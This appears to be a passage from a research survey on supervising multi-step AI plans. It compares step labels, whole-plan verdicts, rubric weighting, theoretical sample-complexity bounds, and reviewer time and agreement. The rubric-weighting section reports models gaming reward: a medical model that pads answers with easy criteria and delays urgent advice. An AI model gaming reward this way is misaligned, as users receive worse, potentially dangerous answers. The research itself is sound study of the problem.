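Suppose each of the 20 steps in a plan states two assumptions. A reviewer checks whether each step delivers what it guarantees and whether each assumption is supported by guarantees from other steps. That takes 20 + 40 = 60 checks, compared with 190 to check every pair of steps. The 60 checks also cover some combinations of three steps, because one assumption can rest on guarantees from several steps. The reviewer must also check that no step undoes a guarantee before another step relies on it, which is much easier if each step lists what it changes or deletes. This method does not cover two steps that each depend on the other's guarantee.

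In the hospital plan, step 9 would assume logs going back up to 30 days and step 2 would guarantee only 7, so comparing the two steps would expose the conflict. But if the writer of step 9 forgot to state that a rollback needs the logs, there would be nothing to compare, and every stated assumption could still hold.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, automate something similar for plans made of tool calls. They represent the plan as a graph, with steps as points and dependencies as links between them, and train a neural network to assess it. Every tool declares which types of input it accepts and which types of output it produces. For a link from tool t_u to tool t_v, one of the network's inputs is

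$$\text{compat}(u,v) = \frac{|\text{out}(t_u) \cap \text{in}(t_v)|}{\max(|\text{in}(t_v)|,\, 1)}$$

If a tool takes an image and a text but the step before it produces only an image, the value is 0.5. The network gives a risk for each step and each link, and a score for the whole plan. If that score is too low, a language model repairs only the high-risk parts of the plan. Compared with the best alternative, the method improved results by 2% on the measure for steps, 9% for links and 16% for complete plans. The gains were larger where relations between steps mattered.

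Declared types capture only part of what a step assumes. In one example from Hao and colleagues, a plan sends a poster and a chart to each other's tools. Both files are images, so comparing types alone would not reveal the swap. The network also uses how well each step's description suits its tool and how often the same tools follow one another in correct plans. The researchers trained it on correct plans they had damaged by replacing tools or removing steps, keeping the types compatible so that the errors were hard to spot.

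### Weights, and what many small scores can hide

Combining scores requires choosing a weight for each, and critics object that the choice is arbitrary. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested alternatives to their weight of 0.7, but a weight that works on one set of benchmarks may not suit hospital migrations.

The choice of weights can change which plan scores higher. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria for individual steps and one for whether the steps fit together, all with equal weight. A plan with a fatal conflict between steps that meets the other 20 criteria scores 20/21, or 0.95. A plan that fits together but misses two criteria for individual steps scores 19/21, or 0.90, so training favours the plan that will fail. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly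 closing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same effect when training a model on medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter model learned from a weighted sum of separate criteria, and its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the key decision right. One answer advised calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters of other material. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce, so the model learned to satisfy the easier criteria.

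One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the output meets all of them. Suppose a model meets two easy criteria with a probability of 0.9 each and a hard one with a probability of 0.2. If the reward is a sum with equal weights, a small increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected reward by the same amount. If the three criteria are grouped and independent, the effect of the increase is proportional to the probability of meeting the other two, which is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an easy criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one. The same increase therefore raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much when it is on the hard criterion.

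Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost score. Having the judge score the entire list at once recovered nearly 40%, which gives some support to judging the whole even when the criteria are local. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds to each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The model trained with this method scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, although it met more of the ordinary criteria.

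Other designs limit how far small scores can add up. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, fixes each category's share of the total in advance, so adding more small checks to a category does not increase its influence. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the score for each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. Even then, criteria with equal weights may not have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for success and failure may be wider on some criteria than on others. If the judge gives 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the total.

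There is also evidence that weighting matters less than this suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement. However, that study concerned evaluation, and weights probably matter more in training, where a model can shift its effort towards whatever is rewarded. If one overall preference replaces all the separate scores, the signal about any one of K equally weighted criteria shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K², according to an informal analysis in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

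A gate removes the need to choose how heavily to penalize the most serious flaws. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion, and counts the additional criteria only once the essential ones are met. For the hospital, the gate could check that the promised rollback is possible. But if nearly every plan fails the check, nearly every reward is 0, and GRPO has little to learn from. A sound plan that the judge wrongly fails also loses all the credit it earned for its steps. This could happen often if the judge is no more reliable than those tested on Plan-RewardBench.

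## How much a label on a part or on the whole can teach, in theory

Theorists compare kinds of feedback by proving how many labelled plans a learner needs with each. They often measure the information in a label in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and much less if one was nearly certain. Labels on individual steps can carry far more information than a label on the whole plan, or none at all, depending on how the steps combine.

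### Two plans small enough to work through

A ten-step plan with one right and one wrong option at each step has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and only the version with all ten right choices passes. A learner that starts with no idea which version is right needs ten bits of information to identify it. A reviewer who labels every step of a single version provides all ten bits, because wherever a choice is labeled "wrong", the other option must be right.

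A random plan passes only once in 1,024 tries. A fail is therefore almost certain in advance, and it rules out just one candidate. On average, the first verdict carries

$$-\tfrac{1}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1}{1024} \;-\; \tfrac{1023}{1024}\log_2\tfrac{1023}{1024} \;\approx\; 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

which is about 900 times less than the step labels carry. A learner that never repeats a plan needs about 512 tries on average to find the right one.

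Much of this difficulty arises because the verdict is only pass or fail. If the verdict were the number of right choices, the learner could change one step at a time and see whether the number went up or down. Nine changes would show which choices were right at nine steps, and the original count would then show whether the tenth was right, so ten plans would be enough.

In the other example, the hospital copies its bookings in two steps. It exports them in format A or B, and then runs an import tool set to format A or B. Suppose the copy works only if the two formats match, but the learner doesn't yet know whether they should match or differ.

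| Export | Import | Does the copy work? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A | B | No |
| B | A | No |
| B | B | Yes |

A reviewer who sees only the export step can't judge it, even knowing the rule. Half of the plans that export in format A work, as do half of those that export in format B, and the same is true of the import step. An honest label on either step alone would be "50%" whether the rule requires the formats to match or to differ, so no number of these labels gives any information about the rule. A verdict on one whole plan is enough to identify the rule, which is one bit of information. A mark on the import step from a reviewer who has read both steps provides the same information.

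### When the value of a plan is the sum of its steps

Most theorems on this subject treat a plan as a sequence of H decisions. At each step the model is in a state, which summarizes what matters about the situation so far, and chooses an action. The state and action together determine a reward between 0 and 1, and the plan's value is the sum of these rewards. The learner has a fixed collection of plans and sees either the reward for every step or only the total.

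In this setting, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from totals is harder only by a factor polynomial in H, such as H² or H³, and not exponential like 2^H. The result requires the collected plans to cover the states and actions that matter. The measure of coverage is

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_h^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

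where the numerator is how often the improved model would be in state s and take action a at step h, and the denominator is how often this happens in the data. In the ten-step example, let the state be just the step number and let the collected plans choose at random. The best plan always makes the right choice at a given step, and half of the collected plans make it too, so C is 2.

The method has three stages. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the known totals, uses the fitted rewards to fill in the missing step labels on other plans, and then runs any algorithm that needs step labels. With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a model is at most on the order of

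$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of plans, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions (which must include the true one), and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For the same accuracy, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many plans.

The fitted rewards could overrate step 1 and underrate step 2 by the same amount and still give correct totals, but Jia and colleagues show that such errors can do little harm. In a good dataset, many different beginnings lead to the same state, and many different continuations follow it. If the errors before that state varied from one beginning to another, some totals would be wrong. The errors on either side must therefore be nearly constant, and a constant error doesn't change which plan looks best.

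Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many plans a learner needs. Let H be the number of steps in a plan, and let ε be how far the learned model may fall short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to H. With one total per plan, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² plans, and no method can do better. With step labels, any method needs at least on the order of H³/ε² plans, as Xie and colleagues proved in 2021. For ten steps and a permitted shortfall of 1, these are 10,000 and 1,000 plans, before constant factors.

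The H⁴ comes from a plan much like the ten-step example. At each of its H steps, one option earns slightly more on average than the other, by Δ. The verdict on the whole plan is always either 0 or H, so it is right on average but very crude. One better choice raises the average verdict by Δ, while individual verdicts have a standard deviation of about H/2, so detecting the difference takes on the order of (H/Δ)² plans. A learner that gets a fixed share of the choices wrong loses on the order of HΔ. Setting that loss equal to ε gives Δ ≈ ε/H, so (H/Δ)² becomes H⁴/ε².

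Labelling every step can reduce the number of plans needed by a factor of H without reducing the number of labels. A fully labelled plan carries H labels, so H³/ε² plans carry H⁴/ε² labels, the same order as the number of whole-plan verdicts. The benefit then depends on how much work each label takes. If a reviewer has to check every step to judge the whole plan, the step labels add almost no work, but if an automatic test gives the verdict, they may take far more work than they save. Only measured review times can show which case is closer to practice.

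The comparison also uses different problems for the two kinds of label, taking the hardest for each. The bound for step labels covers problems in which the learner must also work out where each action leads, which Ren and Xie's example doesn't require. If every step in that example had its own noisy label of 0 or 1, the labels would scatter by only about 1/2, and the same arithmetic would give H²/ε² plans. Step labels would then reduce the number of labels needed on that problem, as well as the number of plans.

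Both papers extend their results to preferences between two plans under the Bradley–Terry model. The bounds keep the same explicit powers of H but gain a constant that grows exponentially with the range of possible totals. When one plan is much better than another, reviewers nearly always choose it, so each additional choice provides little information about the size of the gap. If the range of totals grows with the number of steps, learning from preferences between long plans could require a very large number of comparisons because of this constant.

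### Success rates as step labels

Jia and colleagues also analysed the method behind Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by continuing from it several times and measuring how often the continuations succeed. They found that it matters whether training rewards this success rate or its change from one step to the next.

Suppose a model can begin a two-step plan in two ways. The cautious opening succeeds 60% of the time whatever follows. The bold opening always succeeds with the right follow-up, but the current model always gets the follow-up wrong, so the success rate measured after the bold opening is 0. If the reward is the sum of the success rates after each step, the cautious plan gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the bold plan with the right follow-up gets 0 + 1 = 1, so training would favour the cautious plan even though it succeeds less often.

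Now suppose training rewards changes in the success rate. The current model always takes the cautious opening, so the rate starts at 0.6. The cautious plan earns 0, while the bold plan loses 0.6 at the first step and gains 1 at the second, for a total of 0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes, called advantages, always leaves the best policy unchanged, but rewarding the rates themselves can lead to a worse one. Math-Shepherd rewarded estimated rates and still improved its model, so rewarding rates does not always fail.

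### When every step has to be right

A sum suits a plan in which each mistake costs a little. It doesn't suit one that a single mistake can ruin. If each step is worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the value of such a plan is the product of its steps. Ren and Xie prove that learning from outcomes can then require on the order of 2^H plans, even if C is only 2 and the effect of every action is known. For a learner with n random plans and their verdicts, the expected shortfall in the hardest case is at least

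$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{\,1-H}\right)$$

where the best possible value is 1. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) plans. That is 256 for ten steps and about 280 trillion for fifty.

Real plans lie somewhere between a sum and a product. A badly timed training session costs the hospital a little, while a useless backup could cost it everything. To handle such cases, Ren and Xie measure how much the differences between steps shrink when the steps combine into one outcome. For two theories about which choices are right, they compare the disagreement over individual steps with the disagreement over outcomes:

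$$\frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[(r_h - r'_h)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(R - R')^2\right]}$$

Here r_h and r′_h are the rewards that the two theories assign to step h, R and R′ are the outcomes they predict, and 𝔼 is the average over the collected plans. Suppose two theories differ on all ten steps of the small example, so the numerator is 10. If the outcome is the number of right choices, the denominator is also 10 and the ratio is 1. If the outcome is pass or fail, the theories differ on only two plans in 1,024, and the ratio is 5,120.

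When the largest such ratio and a similar ratio for the planning stage are both small, the required number of plans stays polynomial under some further conditions. One is that the learner already knows the rule for combining the step rewards, whereas a hospital's planners seldom know in advance which mistakes will be fatal and which merely inconvenient.

### When the learner chooses which plans to try

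The learners so far worked from a fixed collection of plans, but in most reinforcement learning the model writes new plans and receives verdicts on those. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this online setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. To learn from outcomes alone, their main algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows as H³/ε² times a measure of how many different situations the model's possible plans can lead to. When that measure is small, learning from outcomes takes only about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards.

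When it is large, the gap can be exponential even for a plan with two steps. In their example, the learner has to find a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. It names a direction at step 1, and the rewards at both steps depend on how close the guess was. If c is the closeness, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for the right one, the average rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + c + \max(0,\, c - \tfrac{2}{3})\right), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - c)$$

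| Closeness of the guess | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (exactly right) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees the step rewards can use them to move closer to the correct direction, and in d dimensions it needs on the order of d² attempts for a given accuracy. The informative parts of those rewards cancel in the total. The candidate directions are far enough apart that every wrong guess gives the same average total, 0.67, so a learner that sees only the total has to try them more or less one by one. With 100 dimensions there can be more than 600 million candidates. A plan has a mild version of this problem whenever a choice saves money at one step and costs about as much at a later one.

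Chen and colleagues also show how a learner can get stuck if it fits a reward model first and then acts on it. In their example, only the choice at step 2 matters. The true rewards are 0.20 for step 1, and 0.20 or 0.19 for the two options at step 2. A wrong model gives 0 for step 1, and 0.38 or 0.39 for the same options. Both predict a total of 0.39 for the second option, so trying it can't reveal which is right. The wrong model predicts only 0.38 for the first option, whose true total is 0.40, so a learner that relies on this model never tries it. The loss is only 0.01 here, but more data of the same kind would never correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the plan together, favoring combinations with high predicted reward that the data have not ruled out.

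### How the signal fades with distance

The position of a step also affects how much an outcome teaches about it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses factories and chains of AI reasoning with the same mathematics. Suppose a plan can be on track or off track, and each later step has a 5% chance of switching it between the two. The more steps follow a mistake, the less the outcome depends on it, because later steps may repair the mistake or spoil a plan that was on track.

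Emadi measures how distinguishable a good step and a bad one are by a quantity Δ² at the step itself. Each later step multiplies it by at most a factor η, which is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81 in the example. After 20 steps, only 1.5% of the signal is left, and telling good from bad takes about 68 times as many outcomes. With n outcomes, a learner can assess steps only up to a certain distance from the end:

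$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

This critical horizon is about 110 steps for a million outcomes with Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, and 32 steps if η is 0.7 instead. More data helps very little, since doubling the number of outcomes at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Writing many plans for the same task also adds limited information, because their results can be correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, 500 plans give about as much information as five independent ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between solutions that share a starting point. At that level, no number of solutions gives more information than about two independent ones.

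The bound applies only where later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. In the hospital plan, the 7-day deletion in step 2 stays in force however many steps follow, so the bound doesn't apply to it. But other mistakes can make it hard to detect from the plan's outcome. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A plan without the early mistake would still fail nearly two-thirds of the time, so a failure is weak evidence of that mistake.

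By the same arithmetic, a reward that adds up step labels can mislead, because it gives these plans 99 points out of 100 on average although most of them fail. Similarly, in Emadi's small test of 50 solutions to grade-school problems, 16% had a step score of at least 0.8 but a wrong answer. Multiplying the labels instead, so that only flawless plans are rewarded, would match the real goal, but at 95% accuracy per step it shrinks the learning signal to about 0.006 (0.95⁹⁹) of its size under the sum. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

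Checking the plan at a few points takes fewer labels than labelling every step, and each step's effect then has to be traced only as far as the next check. When all steps blur the signal equally, even spacing is best, and m checks in an H-step plan leave a longest gap of H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. In a 50-step process with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, assessing the earliest steps from the final result takes about 17,000 outcomes, and a single check at the midpoint reduces this to about 290. If some steps blur the signal more than others, each check should come as late as the available data allow, which puts checks closer together where the signal fades fastest.

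This works only if a half-finished plan can be right or wrong by itself. Emadi acknowledges that a step's validity sometimes depends on the whole sequence, and that only a final inspection works in those cases. The hospital's log conflict is one such case.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The exponential results are consistent with Jia and colleagues' polynomial result because they cover cases that don't meet its conditions. In each case, either the outcome is not a sum of step rewards or the coverage number C is enormous.

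When every step has to be right, the value is a product. It can be rewritten as a sum, with a single reward at the last step, if the state records whether every step so far has been right. But only one in 1,024 random ten-step plans gets every choice right, so C rises from 2 to 1,024. In Chen and colleagues' example, each candidate direction leads to a different state, and no dataset can include each of hundreds of millions of such states often. Step rewards help there because they let the learner draw conclusions about directions it hasn't tried. Emadi's analysis also falls outside Jia and colleagues' conditions because C grows exponentially with the number of steps.

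This matters for language models, where the state is usually the entire text so far, so two plans with different opening sentences never share a state after that point. Jia and colleagues point out, in their discussion of DPO, that covering every state then amounts to covering every complete text. Their theorem still holds, but C can be so large that the guarantee is of little use. The outlook is better if a short summary of the plan so far contains everything that later steps depend on, because many different texts then share a state. Nobody has shown how short such a summary could be for a real plan.

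### Measuring what a written critique can teach

It is hard to count the bits in a written critique, since it can use any words. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) measure the value of such feedback indirectly, by how long a learner could remain uncertain while receiving it. Their learner starts with a list of theories about the task and, after each attempt, discards those that conflict with the feedback. Another attempt is informative only if two remaining theories give different predictions of how good it would be. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible series of informative attempts, give or take a small tolerance. A low number means that a few pieces of feedback can resolve the learner's uncertainty.

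They illustrate it with a solution of L steps, where each step has |S| possible versions and only one sequence is right. The last two columns apply their formulas to ten steps, leaving out constants.

| Feedback on each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, at most on the order of | 2 options per step | 5 options per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |
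| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 20 | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 10 | 10 |
| The complete right solution | constant | 1 | 1 |

The largest drop comes from learning where the first mistake is, which is also what most labels in PRM800K record. An explanation of how to fix the mistake helps more when there are many options to choose from. A step in a written plan has practically unlimited options, so the theory gives a reason to prefer correcting the mistake to just marking it.

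Xu and colleagues also prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than a reward, provided that it always distinguishes theories that predict different rewards. Their guarantees assume that the true theory is among those the learner considers and that the learner can tell which theories a piece of feedback contradicts. A vague or mistaken critique could violate the second assumption. The dimension also isn't a lower bound on difficulty, because it can be infinite for a trivial task if the feedback names the best action but leaves its reward unknown. The four-way comparison rests only on proof, since their experiments, on Battleship and Minesweeper, tested an exploration method and did not compare kinds of feedback.

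### When a step has no value of its own

Nearly all these results assume that each step has a true reward, which depends only on the step and the state in which the model takes it. Even Xu and colleagues' example has one right version of every step. The export and import plan shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose export format x earned a reward r₁(x) and import format y earned r₂(y), and the two added up to 1 for plans that work and 0 for the rest. Adding the equations for the two working plans gives

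$$r_1(A) + r_2(A) + r_1(B) + r_2(B) = 2$$

Adding the equations for the two failing plans gives the same four terms on the left, but their sum now has to be 0, so no such rewards exist. If a learner fits step rewards to the totals anyway, and all four plans are equally common in the data, the best fit gives each plan 0.5 and the learner can't tell good plans from bad ones.

Including the export format in the state at step 2 solves this, because the import then has a definite reward in each state. The learner needs to distinguish only four combinations, and each occurs in a quarter of random plans. But someone has to know which earlier choice matters, in this case the export format. If any earlier choice might matter, the safe course is to include them all, which brings back the coverage problem.

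If the state leaves out the relevant choice, accurate labels can still teach a reward model the wrong lesson. Suppose 90% of the collected plans export in format A, and reviewers read each plan in full and mark the import as wrong whenever the formats differ. A reward model that is given only the import step is trained on data in which format B is marked wrong 90% of the time, so it will give low scores to plans that use B for both steps, even though these plans work. Similarly, a "wrong" label on step 2 of the hospital plan could teach a model never to delete logs after 7 days, even when rollback is promised for only 7 days.

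A whole-plan verdict avoids this error because it makes no claim about either step, but a learner may need very many verdicts to find the faulty combination. A critique that names both steps identifies the combination directly. The theorems can't determine how often a reviewer would need to write such a critique, because that depends on how many flaws in real plans come from combinations of steps.

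## What an hour of a reviewer's time yields

Whether marking faults is worthwhile depends partly on how long it takes. If marking the faults in one plan took as long as judging ten plans as a whole, a developer could collect the ten judgments instead. Several studies have timed reviewers, mostly on texts much shorter than a long plan.

### Marking two answers while comparing them

In the closest comparison, by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators read pairs of long answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They marked what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list of about 40 (such as wordiness or a factual error), and said which answer was better. This took 455 seconds a pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds it took to compare the answers without marking them.

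The extra 36 seconds covered about 10 highlights and 40 ticked reasons per pair. That is barely enough time for the clicking, so marking probably replaced some of the deliberation that a comparison without marking requires. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that their annotators had to read both answers closely and work out what was wrong with each before choosing, so the marks recorded reasoning they had already done.

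CH-Wang and colleagues then trained the Llama model on preference pairs from its rewrites, which fixed one disliked passage at a time, and on several alternatives to those pairs. The table reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise contests. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The 95% confidence intervals are for each model's rating difference from the best model.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best | Elo, AI judge | Difference from the best |
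|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitation of fully rewritten answers | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Plain preferences between two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
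| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | best | 1629 | best |

Marking and rewriting led to a rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for plain preferences. That 169-point gain means winning about 73% of comparisons, but the interval is wide, allowing anything from 51% to 81%, because the human judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models. In a footnote, the paper gives the benefit as a rise from 1612 to 1634 for 9% more annotation time, but 1612 is the rating for full rewrites, which also depend on the marks.

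The paper also says that its method produces about ten preference pairs in the time a plain comparison produces one, but it warns against simply counting pairs. The table supports this warning, since using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points, well within the margin of error. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking even one passage per answer may work well, which would take even less of the reviewer's time.

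Some of the gain may come from the rewriting rather than the marks. The experiment did not test the model's revisions without human feedback, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* found that such revisions were nearly as good as those guided by feedback. The model trained on plain preferences also started from the original Llama model, while those trained on edits started from a version already trained to imitate the rewritten answers. Imitation alone had no benefit, as the second row shows.

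CH-Wang and colleagues also worry that the half-edited versions may be inconsistent in style or goals, and so worse than the text they replace. Suppose a reviewer wants the hospital to switch one clinic at a time and marks step 1, which sets a single date, and step 8, which switches every clinic over one weekend. After the first edit, the plan sets a separate date for each clinic but still switches them all over one weekend. Training would teach the model to prefer this contradictory plan to the original. The risk is probably greater for plans than for answers about a document, because more of a plan's parts depend on one another. Training on the stepwise pairs with DPO, a standard method, could also make the model degenerate badly.

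### Where marking costs more

Wu and colleagues, whose training on marked errors reduced irrelevance and factual mistakes, also timed their annotators. Marking errors and stating preferences each took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. In the marking task, a worker read one answer, marked its errors, identified any missing information in the source passages and rewrote the answer correctly. In the preference task, a worker compared four answers, which gave six pairs. Marking therefore took about four times as long per answer, though an unknown part of that time went to rewriting.

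Most other timings come from machine translation, where researchers have long debated whether evaluators should mark errors or give an overall score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a specialist highlights every error and assigns it a category and a severity. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler method, ESA, in which a translator or bilingual speaker highlights errors as minor or major and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. The typical annotator's median time was 34 seconds a passage with ESA and 49 with MQM. MQM specialists also earned double the hourly wage, so an MQM passage cost nearly three times as much. Both methods involve marking errors, so the difference comes from MQM's categories and specialist training.

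Kocmi and colleagues had no timing data for overall scores given without marking errors, because other teams had collected those scores earlier. They estimate, partly from intuition, that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per passage as overall scoring. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much smaller gap, with MQM costing about one and a half times as much as choosing the better of two translations. This is also an estimate, but the study's professional translators did both tasks on the same texts.

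Marking therefore adds from 9% to 50%, or much more, to the time annotators spend. It added the least where the texts were long, the comparison was hard and annotators could mark as much or as little as they liked. It probably adds a larger percentage when a reader can judge a short passage at a glance or has to find and classify every error.

Times are less safe to compare between studies than within one. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), two groups of professional translators used the same marking method on English–Japanese translations. One group averaged 167 seconds a passage and the other 78, although they were judging partly different translation systems. When the faster group saw three translations of the same passage together, its average fell to 54 seconds a translation. The annotators had to understand the source only once, and part of the saving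 came from marking fewer errors, 1.5 per translation instead of 1.9. Different annotators' scores also moved closer together. Adding a fourth translation to the screen saved no further time.

### Cheaper reviewers

A developer can also save money by hiring less skilled reviewers, which seems easy to do for overall scores because anyone can give one, but those reviewers can misjudge quality. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers who scored Chinese–English translations ranked one professional human translation last of nine entries. Professional translators who marked errors ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation, and professionals who only gave a score from 0 to 6 also ranked it second. The reviewers' skill mattered more here than whether they marked errors.

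AI can do some of the marking. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), annotators saw a translation with likely errors already highlighted and could accept, change or delete the highlights. The final number of marks per passage rose from about 0.5 to 1.6, but the time fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. In a similar test in *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), suggested marks saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. Annotators seem to spend most of their time reading and checking the text, since the savings should have been much larger if placing marks took up most of it.

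Replacing human reviewers with an AI model saves far more. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), evaluating 10,000 translated passages with an AI model costs about $1,720. That is roughly 17 cents a passage, compared with 69 cents for the cheapest human evaluation and $4.80 for professional experts. Ye and Benton's tenfold saving in expert samples from written critiques is hard to convert into hours because their expert was also an AI model. A person might need far longer to write a detailed critique than to give a score.

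### How far reviewers agree

A quick label is worth little if another competent reviewer would have given a different one. The table lists the main measurements of agreement. Alpha and kappa are both 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much two sets of highlighted characters overlap, so it is not directly comparable with alpha or kappa. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied summaries of long documents.

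| Study | What reviewers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Which of two long answers is better | Kappa 0.47 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Exact passages liked or disliked | Negligible |
| Krishna and colleagues | Whether a given clause in a story summary is accurate | Kappa 0.74 |
| Krishna and colleagues | The same for summaries of biomedical articles | Kappa 0.53 |
| Riley and colleagues | Which characters of a translation belong to an error | F1 0.31 to 0.35 |
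| Song and colleagues | Which of two translations is better, without marking | Alpha 0.24 in both language pairs |
| Song and colleagues | The same, calculated from errors marked side by side | Alpha 0.25 and 0.36 |
| Song and colleagues | The same, calculated from errors marked separately | Alpha 0.22 and 0.23 |

Reviewers agree little when they choose what to highlight and much more when they judge text that someone else has selected. Wu and colleagues found the same within one study, where annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The annotators also agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better overall. When a plan has numbered steps, reviewers can judge each step without drawing boundaries.

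Low agreement on highlights can come from incomplete marking as well as from disagreement. CH-Wang and colleagues never asked annotators to mark every fault, so two people could highlight different passages and each accept the other's marks. Riley and colleagues found direct evidence that reviewers miss errors. When professional translators went over their own marks a second time, they deleted about 10% but added 30% to 41% more. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a passage is sound, and a training method that rewards every unmarked step would reward many faulty ones.

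Reviewers sometimes lower the overall score for a fault they didn't mark. Kocmi and colleagues secretly replaced part of some translations with random words, in one case changing "yesterday" to "squirrels tense". Annotators using ESA highlighted the nonsense only 56% of the time, but gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86% of the time. The scores annotators gave after marking also ranked translation systems more accurately than scores calculated from the marks by a formula. This favours asking for both marks and an overall score, since scoring takes seconds once the reviewer has marked the text.

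### Longer texts

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of reviewing summaries of about 200 words, based on stories and scientific articles of several thousand words. Some reviewers rated the accuracy of a whole summary. Others judged whether each clause was accurate, and the summary's score was the share of accurate clauses. On a 100-point scale, different reviewers' scores for the same story summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points with whole-summary ratings and 6.8 with clause judgments. For biomedical summaries, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3.

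Some of this improvement comes from averaging many judgments, which cancels out some of the errors in each. A developer still needs fewer reviewers to get a reliable score. But accuracy is easy to judge in parts, since each clause either matches the source or doesn't. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coherence, which is closer to whether the steps of a plan fit together.

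They also found that scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked summaries much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, although the spread between reviewers grew by 30% to 40%. Sampling half the clauses works for estimating how many errors a text has when there are many, but it works badly for a plan with one fatal flaw. A reviewer who reads a random half of the hospital plan has an even chance of missing the backup command in step 4.

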